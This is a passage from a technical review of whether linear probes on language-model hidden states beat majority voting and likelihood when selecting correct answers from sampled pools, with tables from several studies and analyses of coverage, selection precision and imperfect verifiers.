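The gains on refused questions are a separate matter, because a probe can earn them just by avoiding a refusal.

### What a five-point lead over four samples means

Yudin reports the largest lead over the vote, 56.4% against 51.3%, from three runs with different random seeds. Each figure has a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the runs, which is large relative to the 5.1-point lead. But much of that spread probably affects both selectors equally, since a run with harder questions would lower both scores.

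A better guide is the share of the gap between the vote and the oracle that the probe closed. This averaged 58.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. None of three numbers can lie more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their average, so the probe closed at least 54% of the gap in every run and therefore beat the vote each time.

The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. If each run drew fresh questions, a standard deviation of 3.9 points is about what you would expect with only 160 or so questions per run, and 5.1 points would then be a difference of eight questions.

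Yudin also gives a selection precision of 91.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.7. When at least one of the four samples was correct, the probe returned a correct one nine times out of ten. That sounds excellent until one works out the same figure for the vote. An accuracy of 56.4% at a precision of 91.2% implies a coverage of 61.8%, and the vote's precision is then 51.3/61.8, or 83%. (Working backwards from the 58.4% gives a coverage of 60.0% and a precision of 86% for the vote. The difference is too big to come from averaging over the runs, so the two published figures may use slightly different definitions.)

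On trivia, the Qwen3-14B probe had a selection precision of 88.5% with 32 samples and 90.5% with 16, and only tied with the vote. A precision of about 90% is normal on trivia because most covered questions are easy for the model, so it is weak evidence of the probe's quality.

Even the oracle's accuracy was low, at 60% to 62%, whereas a single random sample from Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 67% of the time in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. One possible cause is strict string matching, in which case part of the probe's gain may come from learning the wording of the reference answers. Harder questions would explain the low accuracy equally well, without casting doubt on the gain.

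On competition maths problems with two samples each, the same kind of probe beat the vote by 2.1 points and was ahead in all three runs. With four samples, the lead shrank to 0.6 points (standard deviation 1.0), which Yudin describes as not statistically significant.

Majority voting over two samples is no better than picking one at random, because the samples either agree or tie. The 2.1 points therefore measure the gain over a random pick. Voting over four samples carries some information, but ties are still common. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, four samples split evenly 37.5% of the time, compared with about 14% for thirty samples. A probe can improve accuracy by breaking those ties, without overruling a majority.

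### A near tie on four collections of questions

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* has the most extensive selection results of the three. It covers two reasoning models and four collections of 1,000 questions each: TriviaQA, the search queries of NQ-open, simple questions about named people, places and things (EntityQuestions), and the much harder SimpleQA. These are the percentages of correct answers with 32 samples:

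| Model | Questions | Vote | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 72.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | EntityQuestions | 23.7 | 23.1 | 36.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | NQ-open | 40.5 | 40.6 | 63.1 |
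| Ministral-3-8B | SimpleQA | 7.8 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

The probe is ahead in three of eight rows and trails by half a point on average. Most of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen's lead on TriviaQA is seven questions in a thousand, which would stand out from chance only if exactly one selector was right on about a dozen questions or fewer.

With Qwen on NQ-open, however, the vote was ahead of the probe by 34 questions. That lead is clear unless the two selectors had different results on more than 300 questions, which seems unlikely. The probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on TriviaQA questions, so the other three collections also test how well it transfers, while the vote needs no training. On TriviaQA itself, the probe was 0.7 points ahead of the vote for one model and 1.1 points behind for the other.

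Drawing more samples did not help Qwen's probe on TriviaQA, which scored 77.8% with both 16 and 32 samples. Over the same range, the vote's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.1% and the oracle's from 86.0% to 87.9%. The gap between the probe and the oracle grew from 2.4 points with two samples to 10.1 with 32, so the larger pool contained additional correct answers that the probe did not select.

The probe's scores are well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.015 on Qwen's trivia answers, compared with 0.178 for the confidence that Qwen itself wrote down. The probe is weaker at comparing answers to the same question. The next table gives within-question AUROC for the probe and for answer frequency (how often an answer occurs among the samples), which is the score a vote uses. Both come from ten samples per question.

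| Questions | Qwen: probe | Qwen: frequency | Ministral: probe | Ministral: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| NQ-open | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| SimpleQA | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.533 |
| All four | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.669 |

The study's headline figure of 0.650 combines all four collections and understates how well Qwen's probe does on trivia, where it reaches 0.743, about level with the vote. Qwen's probe ranks trivia answers slightly better than frequency does and selects the correct answer on slightly more questions. Ministral's probe does worse than frequency at both. In the three rows where the better ranker was not the better selector, the selectors were within 0.6 points of each other.

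Only 266 of the 1,000 trivia questions had both right and wrong answers among Qwen's ten samples. Every selector gets the same result on the other 734, so even a clearly better ranking can change overall accuracy only a little.

If the probe and the vote make different mistakes, combining them should beat both, and there is weak evidence that it does. The study's main purpose was to train a version of Qwen3-14B to state the probe's score as its own confidence. With 16 answers from that model to each trivia question, the majority vote scored 78.6%, the single most confident answer 77.8%, and a vote weighted by confidence 79.1%. The weighted vote beat the most confident answer by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), but its 0.5-point lead over the plain vote may be due to chance (95% interval −0.1 to 1.0). The weights were also the model's stated confidences, which may work better or worse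 than the probe scores themselves.

### Why the three studies disagree

Some of the disagreement seems to come from the vote. For the six models with a figure for random choice, one can compare how much each selector improved on it:

| Model | Vote minus random | Probe minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +11 | +8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +10 | +10 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +6.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.2 | +4.9 |
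| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +4 | +6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +3 | +7 |

The probe always gained between about 5 and 10 points. The vote's gain varied more, from 3 to 11, and the probe gained more than the vote for the three models where voting helped least. Voting probably gained so much with base models sampled at temperature 1 because they make many scattered errors, which a vote removes. When a model repeats one error in most samples, only the probe could still pick a correct answer.

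This is a pattern across six models, and nobody designed an experiment to test it. It is also partly arithmetic, because if a vote does badly by chance, its gain shrinks and the probe's lead over it grows by the same amount. A proper test would hold the model fixed and raise the temperature, to see whether the probe loses its lead as the wrong answers become more varied.

The small number of samples may explain Yudin's large gain, but the evidence is mixed. On maths, the lead over the vote shrank when the pool grew from two samples to four. On TriviaQA, however, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* stayed close to the vote at every pool size tested, including small ones, so using four samples doesn't by itself guarantee a five-point lead.

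The training objective is the only explanation that has been tested directly, in Yudin's comparison of pairwise and single-answer training. That experiment shows that the objective can matter when the model and data are held fixed. It doesn't show that the objective explains why the three studies got different results, because Orgad and colleagues also trained on single answers and still beat the vote with both Instruct models. Nobody has retrained the Qwen3-14B probe on pairs, though this would take little compute, since most of the compute goes into generating the samples.

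A more flexible classifier probably would not improve reranking. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* replaced its linear probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden units, pooled AUROC for Qwen went from 0.948 to 0.946 on TriviaQA and from 0.826 to 0.835 on NQ-open. However, the network was trained on the same answers with the same objective, so its training did no more than the linear probe's to teach it to rank answers to one question.

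The choice of token could well be lowering accuracy too. The Qwen and Ministral probes use the hidden state just before the answer begins, while the other two studies include the answer itself, where Orgad and colleagues had the most success in detecting errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also tried the last answer token and reports that the position it chose was always close to the best, but a position that is close to the best for estimating confidence may not be for selecting answers. The choice of layer is less likely to be the cause, since Qwen's selection accuracy hardly changed from one layer to another.

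Yudin's probe also combines several layers. The useful information was spread across the layers on trivia but concentrated in the last third on maths. Combining layers may therefore help with factual questions in a way that testing them one at a time would miss. This is a guess, because the published comparison looks at where the information lies, not how much accuracy each layer adds.

The most obvious difference between the study that found a tie and the other two is that its model reasons before answering. In the samples from Qwen3-14B, the right name appeared somewhere in the chain of thought 76% of the time. The final answer was correct in 89% of those cases and in 20% of the others. The outcome is therefore largely settled before the model reaches the token that the probe uses, and the hidden state there may be much the same whether the reasoning led to the right name or the wrong one.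 The prompt's instruction to think about confidence could add to this, since it may fill the hidden state with information about the question as a whole.

All of this is conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites 2025 work by Servedio and colleagues, who found that hidden states only weakly identified the correct response among a model's own samples. Their models did not reason before answering. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off when comparing votes, so a probe could be tried on them in the same mode.

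Differences in how the studies merge equivalent answers probably do little to explain why *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found no gain. A better merging rule would probably strengthen the vote in that study and leave the probe further behind.

The concern with Orgad and colleagues' comparison is the reverse, that the vote may have been too easy to beat if it counted "JFK" and "Kennedy" separately. The category scores give an indirect check. The vote scored 0.99 on questions where at least half, but not all, of Mistral-7B-Instruct's samples were correct. If different wordings had often split the correct answers, a wrong answer would have won more of those votes. Splitting could still have mattered on closer questions, where a few votes decide the result.

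The same check isn't possible for Yudin's vote, where splitting correct answers across wordings does more damage because there are only four samples. If three samples are correct but worded differently, the vote is a four-way tie, and breaking it at random picks the wrong answer one time in four. A probe that scores each sample separately avoids this problem. Rescoring the same samples with a vote that merges equivalent answers would show how much of the five-point lead remains.

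## Choosing among a thousand answers to questions about obscure entities

On most trivia questions, the choice of selector makes little difference because the model's samples are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used much harder questions and sampled far more answers, 1,000 per question. Averaged over three models, selecting with their probe gave a correct answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.3% for the best other selection rule in the comparison.

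### Questions that are hard to guess and easy to grade

The questions come from EntityQuestions, which fits entries from the database Wikidata into fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Gekhman and colleagues wanted answers that a model couldn't easily guess, so they excluded questions about capitals, because there are only about 200 of them, and professions, because a model can name a common one and often be right. They also wanted each question to have a single correct answer, so they excluded birthplaces, where a city, a state and a country could all be correct.

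Only five of the 24 kinds of question passed both tests. Of these, the researchers dropped questions about someone's child, which often depend on knowing the spouse, and kept those about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They removed questions that had several reference answers or contained their own answer, then drew 500 of each kind. If the LLM judge left any sampled answer ungraded, they dropped the whole question, because deleting only that answer would have left the pool incomplete. They set aside a tenth of the remaining questions for choosing the probe's layer. This left 1,770 test questions for Llama 3 8B, 1,683 for Mistral 7B and 1,735 for Gemma 2 9B. All three models were versions trained to follow instructions.

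Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 per question. A thousand samples cover nearly everything a model is at all likely to say. On the author questions, Mistral's last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found so far. The judge's totals for the spouse questions average more than 200 different answers per question, nearly all of them wrong.

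### A gain of 12%, or 2.5 points, or 1.4 points

These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, with the probe's lead in percentage points:

| Selector | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Sequence likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
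| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| *Probe's lead over greedy* | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| *Probe's lead over the best other rule* | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The 12% gain that the paper reports for the probe is relative to greedy decoding's accuracy. In absolute terms, the gain is 2.5 percentage points, or one extra correct answer for every 40 questions. Ranking answers by likelihood accounts for 1.1 of those points and requires no training, since it only finds probable answers that greedy decoding missed. The probe adds the other 1.4, or about one correct answer in 70 questions.

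Majority vote and likelihood never differ by more than 0.6 points. At temperature 1, an answer's share of the vote estimates its likelihood, so with 1,000 samples the two baselines are nearly equivalent. Their closeness also suggests that the vote counted exact strings, or merged very few of them. A vote that merged different wordings of the same name might have done better.

The probe beats the vote by 1.7 points for Llama and 2.3 points for Mistral. On trivia, using 30 samples, Orgad and colleagues' probe beat the vote by 2 points for Llama 3 8B and 4 points for Mistral 7B, both instruction-tuned. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign that the probe's advantage grew with the number of samples.

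### Could the lead over likelihood be luck?

Gekhman and colleagues tested each selector against greedy decoding. They shuffled the questions, split them into 200 groups and ran a paired t-test on the groups' accuracies. The gains from the probe and from likelihood were both statistically significant for all three models. They reported no test of the probe against likelihood or the vote, though that comparison matters more to anyone deciding whether to train a probe.

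The published figures only partly settle whether the probe's lead over the best other rule could be luck. The lead is about 30 questions for Llama, 34 for Mistral and 9 for Gemma. Whether it could be luck depends on how many questions only one of the two selectors got right. At the usual 5% level, the leads would be statistically significant if that number were below about 235 for Llama, 295 for Mistral and 20 for Gemma.

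The paper doesn't give those counts, but Gemma's result against greedy decoding suggests they are small. The probe led there by only about 17 questions, and a lead that small can pass the test only if the two methods split on fewer than about a hundred questions. If the probe and its rivals split about as rarely with the other two models, the leads of 30 and 34 questions are real. Gemma's lead of nine questions could easily be luck.

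### The selector that is missing from the table

The selection table omits P(True), the strongest of the three output-based scores in the paper's ranking test. The probe's 1.4-point lead is therefore over the weaker output-based scores, and the table can't show whether the probe selects answers better than P(True) does.

Returning the answer with the highest P(True) might have worked badly, as it did for the Volvo B58 and on Taubenfeld and colleagues' reasoning problems. But a vote weighted by P(True) beat an ordinary vote in their experiments and would have been a strong alternative here. Gekhman and colleagues had already computed P(True) for all the candidates, so either method would have taken almost no extra compute.

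### Why Gemma has the largest gap in ranking and the smallest gain in accuracy

The ranking test measures $K$, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average $K$ than every output-based score, and its lead over the best of them was statistically significant each time. The relative gap averaged 40% across the three models. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral.

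One might expect the model with the largest gap to gain most from reranking. The results go the other way:

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's $K$ above the best output-based score | 14% | about 49% | 57% |
| Probe's accuracy above greedy decoding | 14.9% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Probe's accuracy above random choice | 9.0 points | 9.7 points | 12.4 points |

Part of the explanation is that the first two rows use different baselines. The gap in $K$ is relative to P(True), while the gain in accuracy is relative to greedy decoding. Llama's gap is small because its P(True) ranks answers nearly as well as the probe does. Its two likelihood scores rank them much less well, and greedy decoding is closely related to those scores. Llama's 14% therefore shows that Llama is good at checking answers when asked, but it is weak evidence of how far a probe can improve on its greedy answers.

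A probe's gain over greedy decoding also depends on how accurate the samples are. Gemma's samples are correct 11.3% of the time, against 22.7% for its greedy answers, so its probe has to make up that difference before it improves on greedy decoding. Compared with choosing a sample at random, Gemma's probe gained the most and Llama's the least, which is the same order as the gaps in $K$. This is weak evidence, since three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. A plain vote also gained the most with Gemma (11.3 points), so much of the improvement comes from discarding scattered errors, which doesn't require the hidden states.

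$K$ can also rise without changing which answer comes first. If a pool holds one correct answer and 200 different wrong ones, moving the correct answer from above 120 of the wrong ones to above 190 raises $K$ from 0.60 to 0.95, a relative gain of 58%, but the selector still returns a wrong answer. Moving it from above 199 to above all 200 raises $K$ by only half a percent, but the selector then returns the correct answer. A relative gap can be large only if the lower of the two $K$ values is well below 1. Since $K$ can't exceed 1, a 57% average gap means that for at least one kind of question, Gemma's best output-based score ordered no more than 64% of the pairs correctly.

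The two tests use different candidates. For 56% of the questions, on average, none of the thousand samples was correct. $K$ still includes these questions because Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer by hand whenever the model had not produced it. Ranking the added answer highly raises $K$ but can't help a selector restricted to the samples.

The difference in prompts may also be a cause. Llama and Mistral were told to output "None" if they could not answer, while Gemma's prompt did not include that option. "None" is never correct, so when it is the most probable answer, greedy decoding, likelihood and the vote will all tend to choose it and get the question wrong. A probe that has learned to give "None" a low score will choose a guess instead, and some guesses are right. This would raise the probe's gain for Llama and Mistral but not for Gemma, as in the table. This is a conjecture,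 because the paper doesn't report how often "None" came up. Removing "None" from every pool and rerunning the selectors would test it.

### Two readings of the result

Gekhman and colleagues take the accuracy gain as further evidence that a model's hidden states can be used to check its own answers. They put more weight on the ranking test, which they regard as strong evidence of hidden knowledge. They didn't look for the best possible probe, arguing that a single internal score that beats the output-based ones is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists.

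That argument covers only one side of the comparison, because someone may still find a better output-based score. The probe was also trained on labelled questions of the same four kinds as the test, while the output-based scores had no such training. A more cautious reading of the selection result is that this training gave the probe an advantage of about 1.4 points over likelihood on familiar types of question.

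Other work gives some reason to think better output-based scores could narrow the gap. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* finds that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among the high-probability candidates in its output distribution. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compares the best probe on logic problems with the hidden-state direction the model uses to produce its verdict. At 0.6 billion parameters, that direction achieved 75% of the probe's separation between true and false conclusions, and by 4 billion the two were indistinguishable.

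Neither finding refutes the ranking result. Gemma's probe was 57% ahead of P(True), so a better prompt would have to improve P(True) a great deal to match it. There is fairly strong evidence that the probe ranks obscure answers better than the tested output scores do, but only weak evidence that this makes it much better at selecting answers.

It is also unclear whether the probe detects what this particular model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether probes predict the correctness of a model's answers better from that model's hidden states than from another model's. Over the full test sets, no model's own states had a reliable advantage. They did have one on factual questions where the models disagreed, most consistently on TriviaQA and HotPotQA (a collection of questions that combine several facts), and Qwen3-32B followed the same pattern. So some of a probe's signal is specific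 to the model that wrote the answer, and some is available to any model that reads the question and answer. Reranking Gemma's answers with a probe on Llama's hidden states would show how much of the selection gain comes from each.

### Larger and newer models

Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 9 billion parameters because of the amount of computing required, and no one appears to have directly repeated the thousand-sample experiment on a larger model. The closest test is the one on EntityQuestions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. On two newer reasoning models, a probe trained only on trivia roughly tied with the vote. This result is less favourable to the probe, but the test was also harder.

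Other studies use multiple-choice questions to compare probes with models' own answers at several model sizes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the correct option and found that they were consistently more accurate than the answers Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave. Multiple-choice questions always include the correct answer among the candidates, which makes the task easier for a probe than choosing from sampled answers.

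*LUMOS* tested three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. These are its percentages for questions about facts from web text that the models saw in training:

| Model size | Answer accuracy, no examples | Probe, no examples | Answer accuracy, five examples | Probe, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| 13B | 74.3 | 82.5 | 75.1 | 83.6 |
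| 32B | 80.2 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

Without examples in the prompt, the probe's lead shrinks from 13 points to 8 and then disappears as models get larger, and the paper concludes that the gap narrows with scale. But with five worked examples, the lead is 5.5 points at 7B and 5.4 at 32B, so the trend depends on the prompt. The probe figures measure how well hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers, not the accuracy of a selector, so the differences are only a rough guide to what reranking could gain.

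Tests that use no probe suggest that larger models still fail to produce facts they have stored. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in every model except the three least accurate, and the share was no lower in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The token gives away part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. As a control, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones of the same answer type that were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, even when these were not among their top candidates.

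*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in commercial models. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the tested facts by its measure, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. That measure is based on the models' answers, so it doesn't show that a probe could find the facts they failed to recall.

When the same models reasoned before answering, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning brings out correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable, even for simple questions with no steps to work through. For a newer model, then, the alternative to a probe may be to have the model reason first, instead of sampling more answers. However, a model that invents a fact while reasoning becomes more likely to give a wrong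 final answer. The same study raised accuracy by favouring reasoning without invented facts. This method also chooses among samples, but it judges the text of the reasoning instead of the model's hidden states.

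## How the candidate pool limits the gain

In Gekhman and colleagues' thousand-sample experiment, most of the probe's wrong answers came on questions where none of the samples was correct. Accuracy is coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct sample) multiplied by selection precision (the share of those questions on which the probe picks a correct sample). Drawing more samples raises coverage but can lower precision.

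### Answers never sampled and answers not chosen

The oracle was right on 44.3% of the questions on average. The probe was right on 23.7%, so it chose correctly on just over half of the covered questions. These are the percentages for each model:

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (the oracle's accuracy) | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe's accuracy | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
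| Probe's selection precision | 57 | 57 | 48 | 53 |
| Errors with no correct sample | 55.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 55.7 |
| Errors despite a correct sample | 18.8 | 16.9 | 26.1 | 20.6 |

About 73% of the probe's errors were on questions with no correct sample. On easier questions, errors are split more evenly between those with no correct sample and those where the probe failed to pick a correct one. With 32 samples per trivia question, the Qwen3-14B probe was wrong on 22.2% of questions, including the 12.1% of all questions that had no correct sample.

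The precision of 53% may overstate how well the probe selects answers. For about 8% of the questions, every sample was correct, and Gekhman and colleagues left these questions out of their ranking test. If the selection test included them, any selector would get them right, and the probe's precision on the other covered questions would be about 43%.

However, some of the 20.6 points may be impossible for any probe to recover. A model that names hundreds of possible spouses will occasionally name the right one without having learned who it is. Such a guess counts towards coverage, but the hidden states would contain nothing to mark it as correct. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing explains some of the correct samples that the probe missed. Guessing might also explain why Gemma had the highest coverage and the lowest precision, since its prompt didn't offer "None" as an answer.

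### Adding the reference answer by hand

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the selection test after adding the reference answer to the 64% of pools that lacked it. The probe's average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%, with gains of 11.9 points for Mistral, 9.1 for Llama and 3.9 for Gemma.

Adding the reference answer to the candidate pool measures how much this probe would gain if a better way of generating candidates always found the correct answer. It can't be used as a method because it requires already having the answer. The estimate is also optimistic, because a real generator would add new wrong answers along with the correct one.

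Even with a correct answer in every pool, the probe chose wrongly on 68% of questions. If the whole 8.3-point gain came from questions with no correct sample, the probe picked the added correct answer on about 15% of them. A perfect selector would have gained 20.6 points from the original samples alone. Most errors come from missing answers, but supplying those answers helps less than one would expect unless the selector also improves.

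The paper's most striking evidence of hidden knowledge comes from the questions on which the probe picked the added answer. Gekhman and colleagues report in the introduction that on 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. They later give a figure of 7.2% for cases where the answer's likelihood is also below 1%. This extra condition should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 1% would almost certainly appear in a thousand samples, so the two figures probably differ for some other reason. When they ranked by likelihood instead, adding the reference answer never produced a new perfect ranking.

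Wording is a possible confound. The probe's correct training examples all matched the reference answer's wording, so it could have learned to favour names in the form that Wikidata uses. The added answer always has that form, while a sampled answer may not. One could test this by adding another question's reference answer, which is wrong but has the same form, and counting how often the probe chooses it.

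### More samples bring more rivals

Coverage rises quickly over the first few samples and then slowly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, the share of trivia questions with at least one correct answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct levelled off at around 30 samples, so Orgad and colleagues used pools of 30. The total probability of the answers in Gekhman and colleagues' pools levelled off similarly.

Coverage flattens because questions differ so much in difficulty. For example, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition maths problems. If every problem had that rate, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

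The remaining answers may still be reachable after a plateau. If the correct answer has a probability of one in a thousand, 30 samples have a 3% chance of including it and 1,000 samples have a 63% chance. Iyengar shows that if the density of per-sample success rates $p$ behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$ near zero, the share of questions with no correct sample eventually shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. With $\alpha = 0.3$, ten times as many samples would halve the number of such questions.

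Correct answers that first appear late in sampling are of little use to a majority vote, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples won't win. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can still pick such an answer. But late samples also contain new wrong answers, and any of them could outscore the right one.

Suppose the correct answer outscores each wrong answer with probability 0.9, and that these comparisons are independent. With $n$ wrong answers, the correct answer ranks first with probability $0.9^n$, which is 0.90 for one wrong answer, 0.59 for five and 0.12 for twenty. Under these assumptions, even a probe with a good within-question AUROC of 0.9 would rarely select the correct answer from a pool with twenty different wrong answers.

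But the comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same correct answer. If it outscores nineteen rivals, it probably has a high score and will outscore the twentieth too. Let $u$ be the share of possible wrong answers that a question's correct answer outscores. If the wrong answers are independent draws, the correct one comes first with probability

$$E[u^n] \ge (E[u])^n$$

where the average $E$ is over questions. The independent model takes $u$ to be 0.9 for every question, which gives the lowest possible result for that average. If $u$ is instead 1 on 80% of questions and 0.5 on the rest, the average is still 0.9 but the result is very different:

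| Wrong answers in the pool | $u$ is always 0.9 | $u$ is 1 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Gekhman and colleagues' results look more like the last column. Their models gave over 200 different answers to the average spouse question. If that many answers were scored independently, the correct one would almost never come first. Yet across all four kinds of question, the probe chose correctly on about half of the covered questions. The comparison is loose, since the covered questions are easier and the models probably gave fewer wrong answers to them.

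### Imperfect verifiers

A version of this problem arises when programmers sample programs from a model until one passes its tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and a larger set of hidden tests to determine correctness. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. More sampling can't remove these errors, because the verifier accepts them. For several weak models, even unlimited attempts would give lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

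Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. Candidates were accepted or rejected one at a time, so the result would apply to a probe that returns the first answer above a threshold, but it doesn't carry over directly to picking the highest-scoring answer from a pool.

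Iyengar derives formulas for both procedures. For the first, suppose a fraction $p$ of the samples is correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. With unlimited samples, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

A verifier with $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If one sample in ten is correct, 50% of the answers it accepts are correct. That share falls to 8% if only one sample in a hundred is correct, which is closer to the situation with obscure facts.

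When the selector returns the top-scoring candidate, its accuracy with $N$ samples is

$$P_N = N\,p\,E\big[H(Y)^{N-1}\big]$$

where $Y$ is the score of a random correct answer and $H(Y)$ is the chance that another random sample scores no higher. The formula assumes that no two samples tie; Iyengar gives a second version for scores that fall into bins. As $N$ grows, only the highest scores matter, and accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among the samples at the very top of the range.

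For example, suppose 20% of the samples for a question are correct, and a verifier gives each sample a high or low score. It gives the high score to half of the correct samples and 5% of the wrong ones, and breaks ties at random.

| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 39% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 71% |

High-scoring samples make up 14% of all samples, and correct high-scoring samples make up 10%, so the limit on accuracy is 10/14, or 71%. In this case, drawing more samples eventually stops increasing accuracy but never reduces it. Accuracy falls only if wrong answers become more common at the top of the score range, as happens when a few of them score higher than every correct answer.

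Real verifiers also share mistakes. On 500 competition maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges, so adding more judges won't catch them. On a similar collection, coverage rose to 98% while majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a related theoretical result that the average reward from best-of-N selection may stop improving with $N$ when coverage is limited.

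Iyengar's method measures the generator and the verifier on a small labelled set and uses the results to set how many samples to draw. It came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Anyone training a probe already has labelled questions and could use some of them to set the pool size. All of Iyengar's tests use maths, science, programming or software engineering, so the figures may not hold for factual recall, though the practical advice probably does.

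### Temperature, duplicates and paraphrases

The number of samples is a poor measure of how much choice a pool offers. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct thirty times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Twenty-nine of the answers were "Caerleon" and one was "Blaenavon", which is correct. When they asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the answers included 22 different names, of which only Frederick Forsyth was correct. The correct town has to beat one wrong answer and the correct author has to beat 21, so under the independent model, with a 0.9 chance of winning each comparison, the town would come first 90% of the time and the author 11% of the time.

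The 29 copies of "Caerleon" make no difference if the model returns a bare name, because every copy then has the same hidden state and the same score. If the model writes a sentence, the text before the name differs between samples, and so does the score. The wrong town then has 29 chances at a high score, while the right town has only one. Averaging the scores of samples that give the same answer would remove this advantage.

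Paraphrases can make either a right or a wrong answer more likely to be selected. In Gekhman and colleagues' pools, 64% of questions had no answer in the reference wording and 56% had no correct answer in any wording, so about 8% had a correct answer only in other words. Wording can change the score a great deal. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, for example. On a few questions, a model added varying remarks to its answer, such as "Helen. This answer relates to the Greek mythology context," producing many different correct strings. Gekhman and colleagues checked that removing these cases didn't affect their findings.

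Raising the temperature spreads the samples over more answers, but not necessarily over more correct ones. In this invented example, each answer is a single token. At temperature 1, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, the right answer has 0.1, and thirty other wrong answers have 0.01 each. The last two columns are for a pool of 30 samples.

| Temperature | Right answer's probability | Chance that the pool holds it | Expected number of different wrong answers |
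|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 56% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 96% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 91% | 16.7 |

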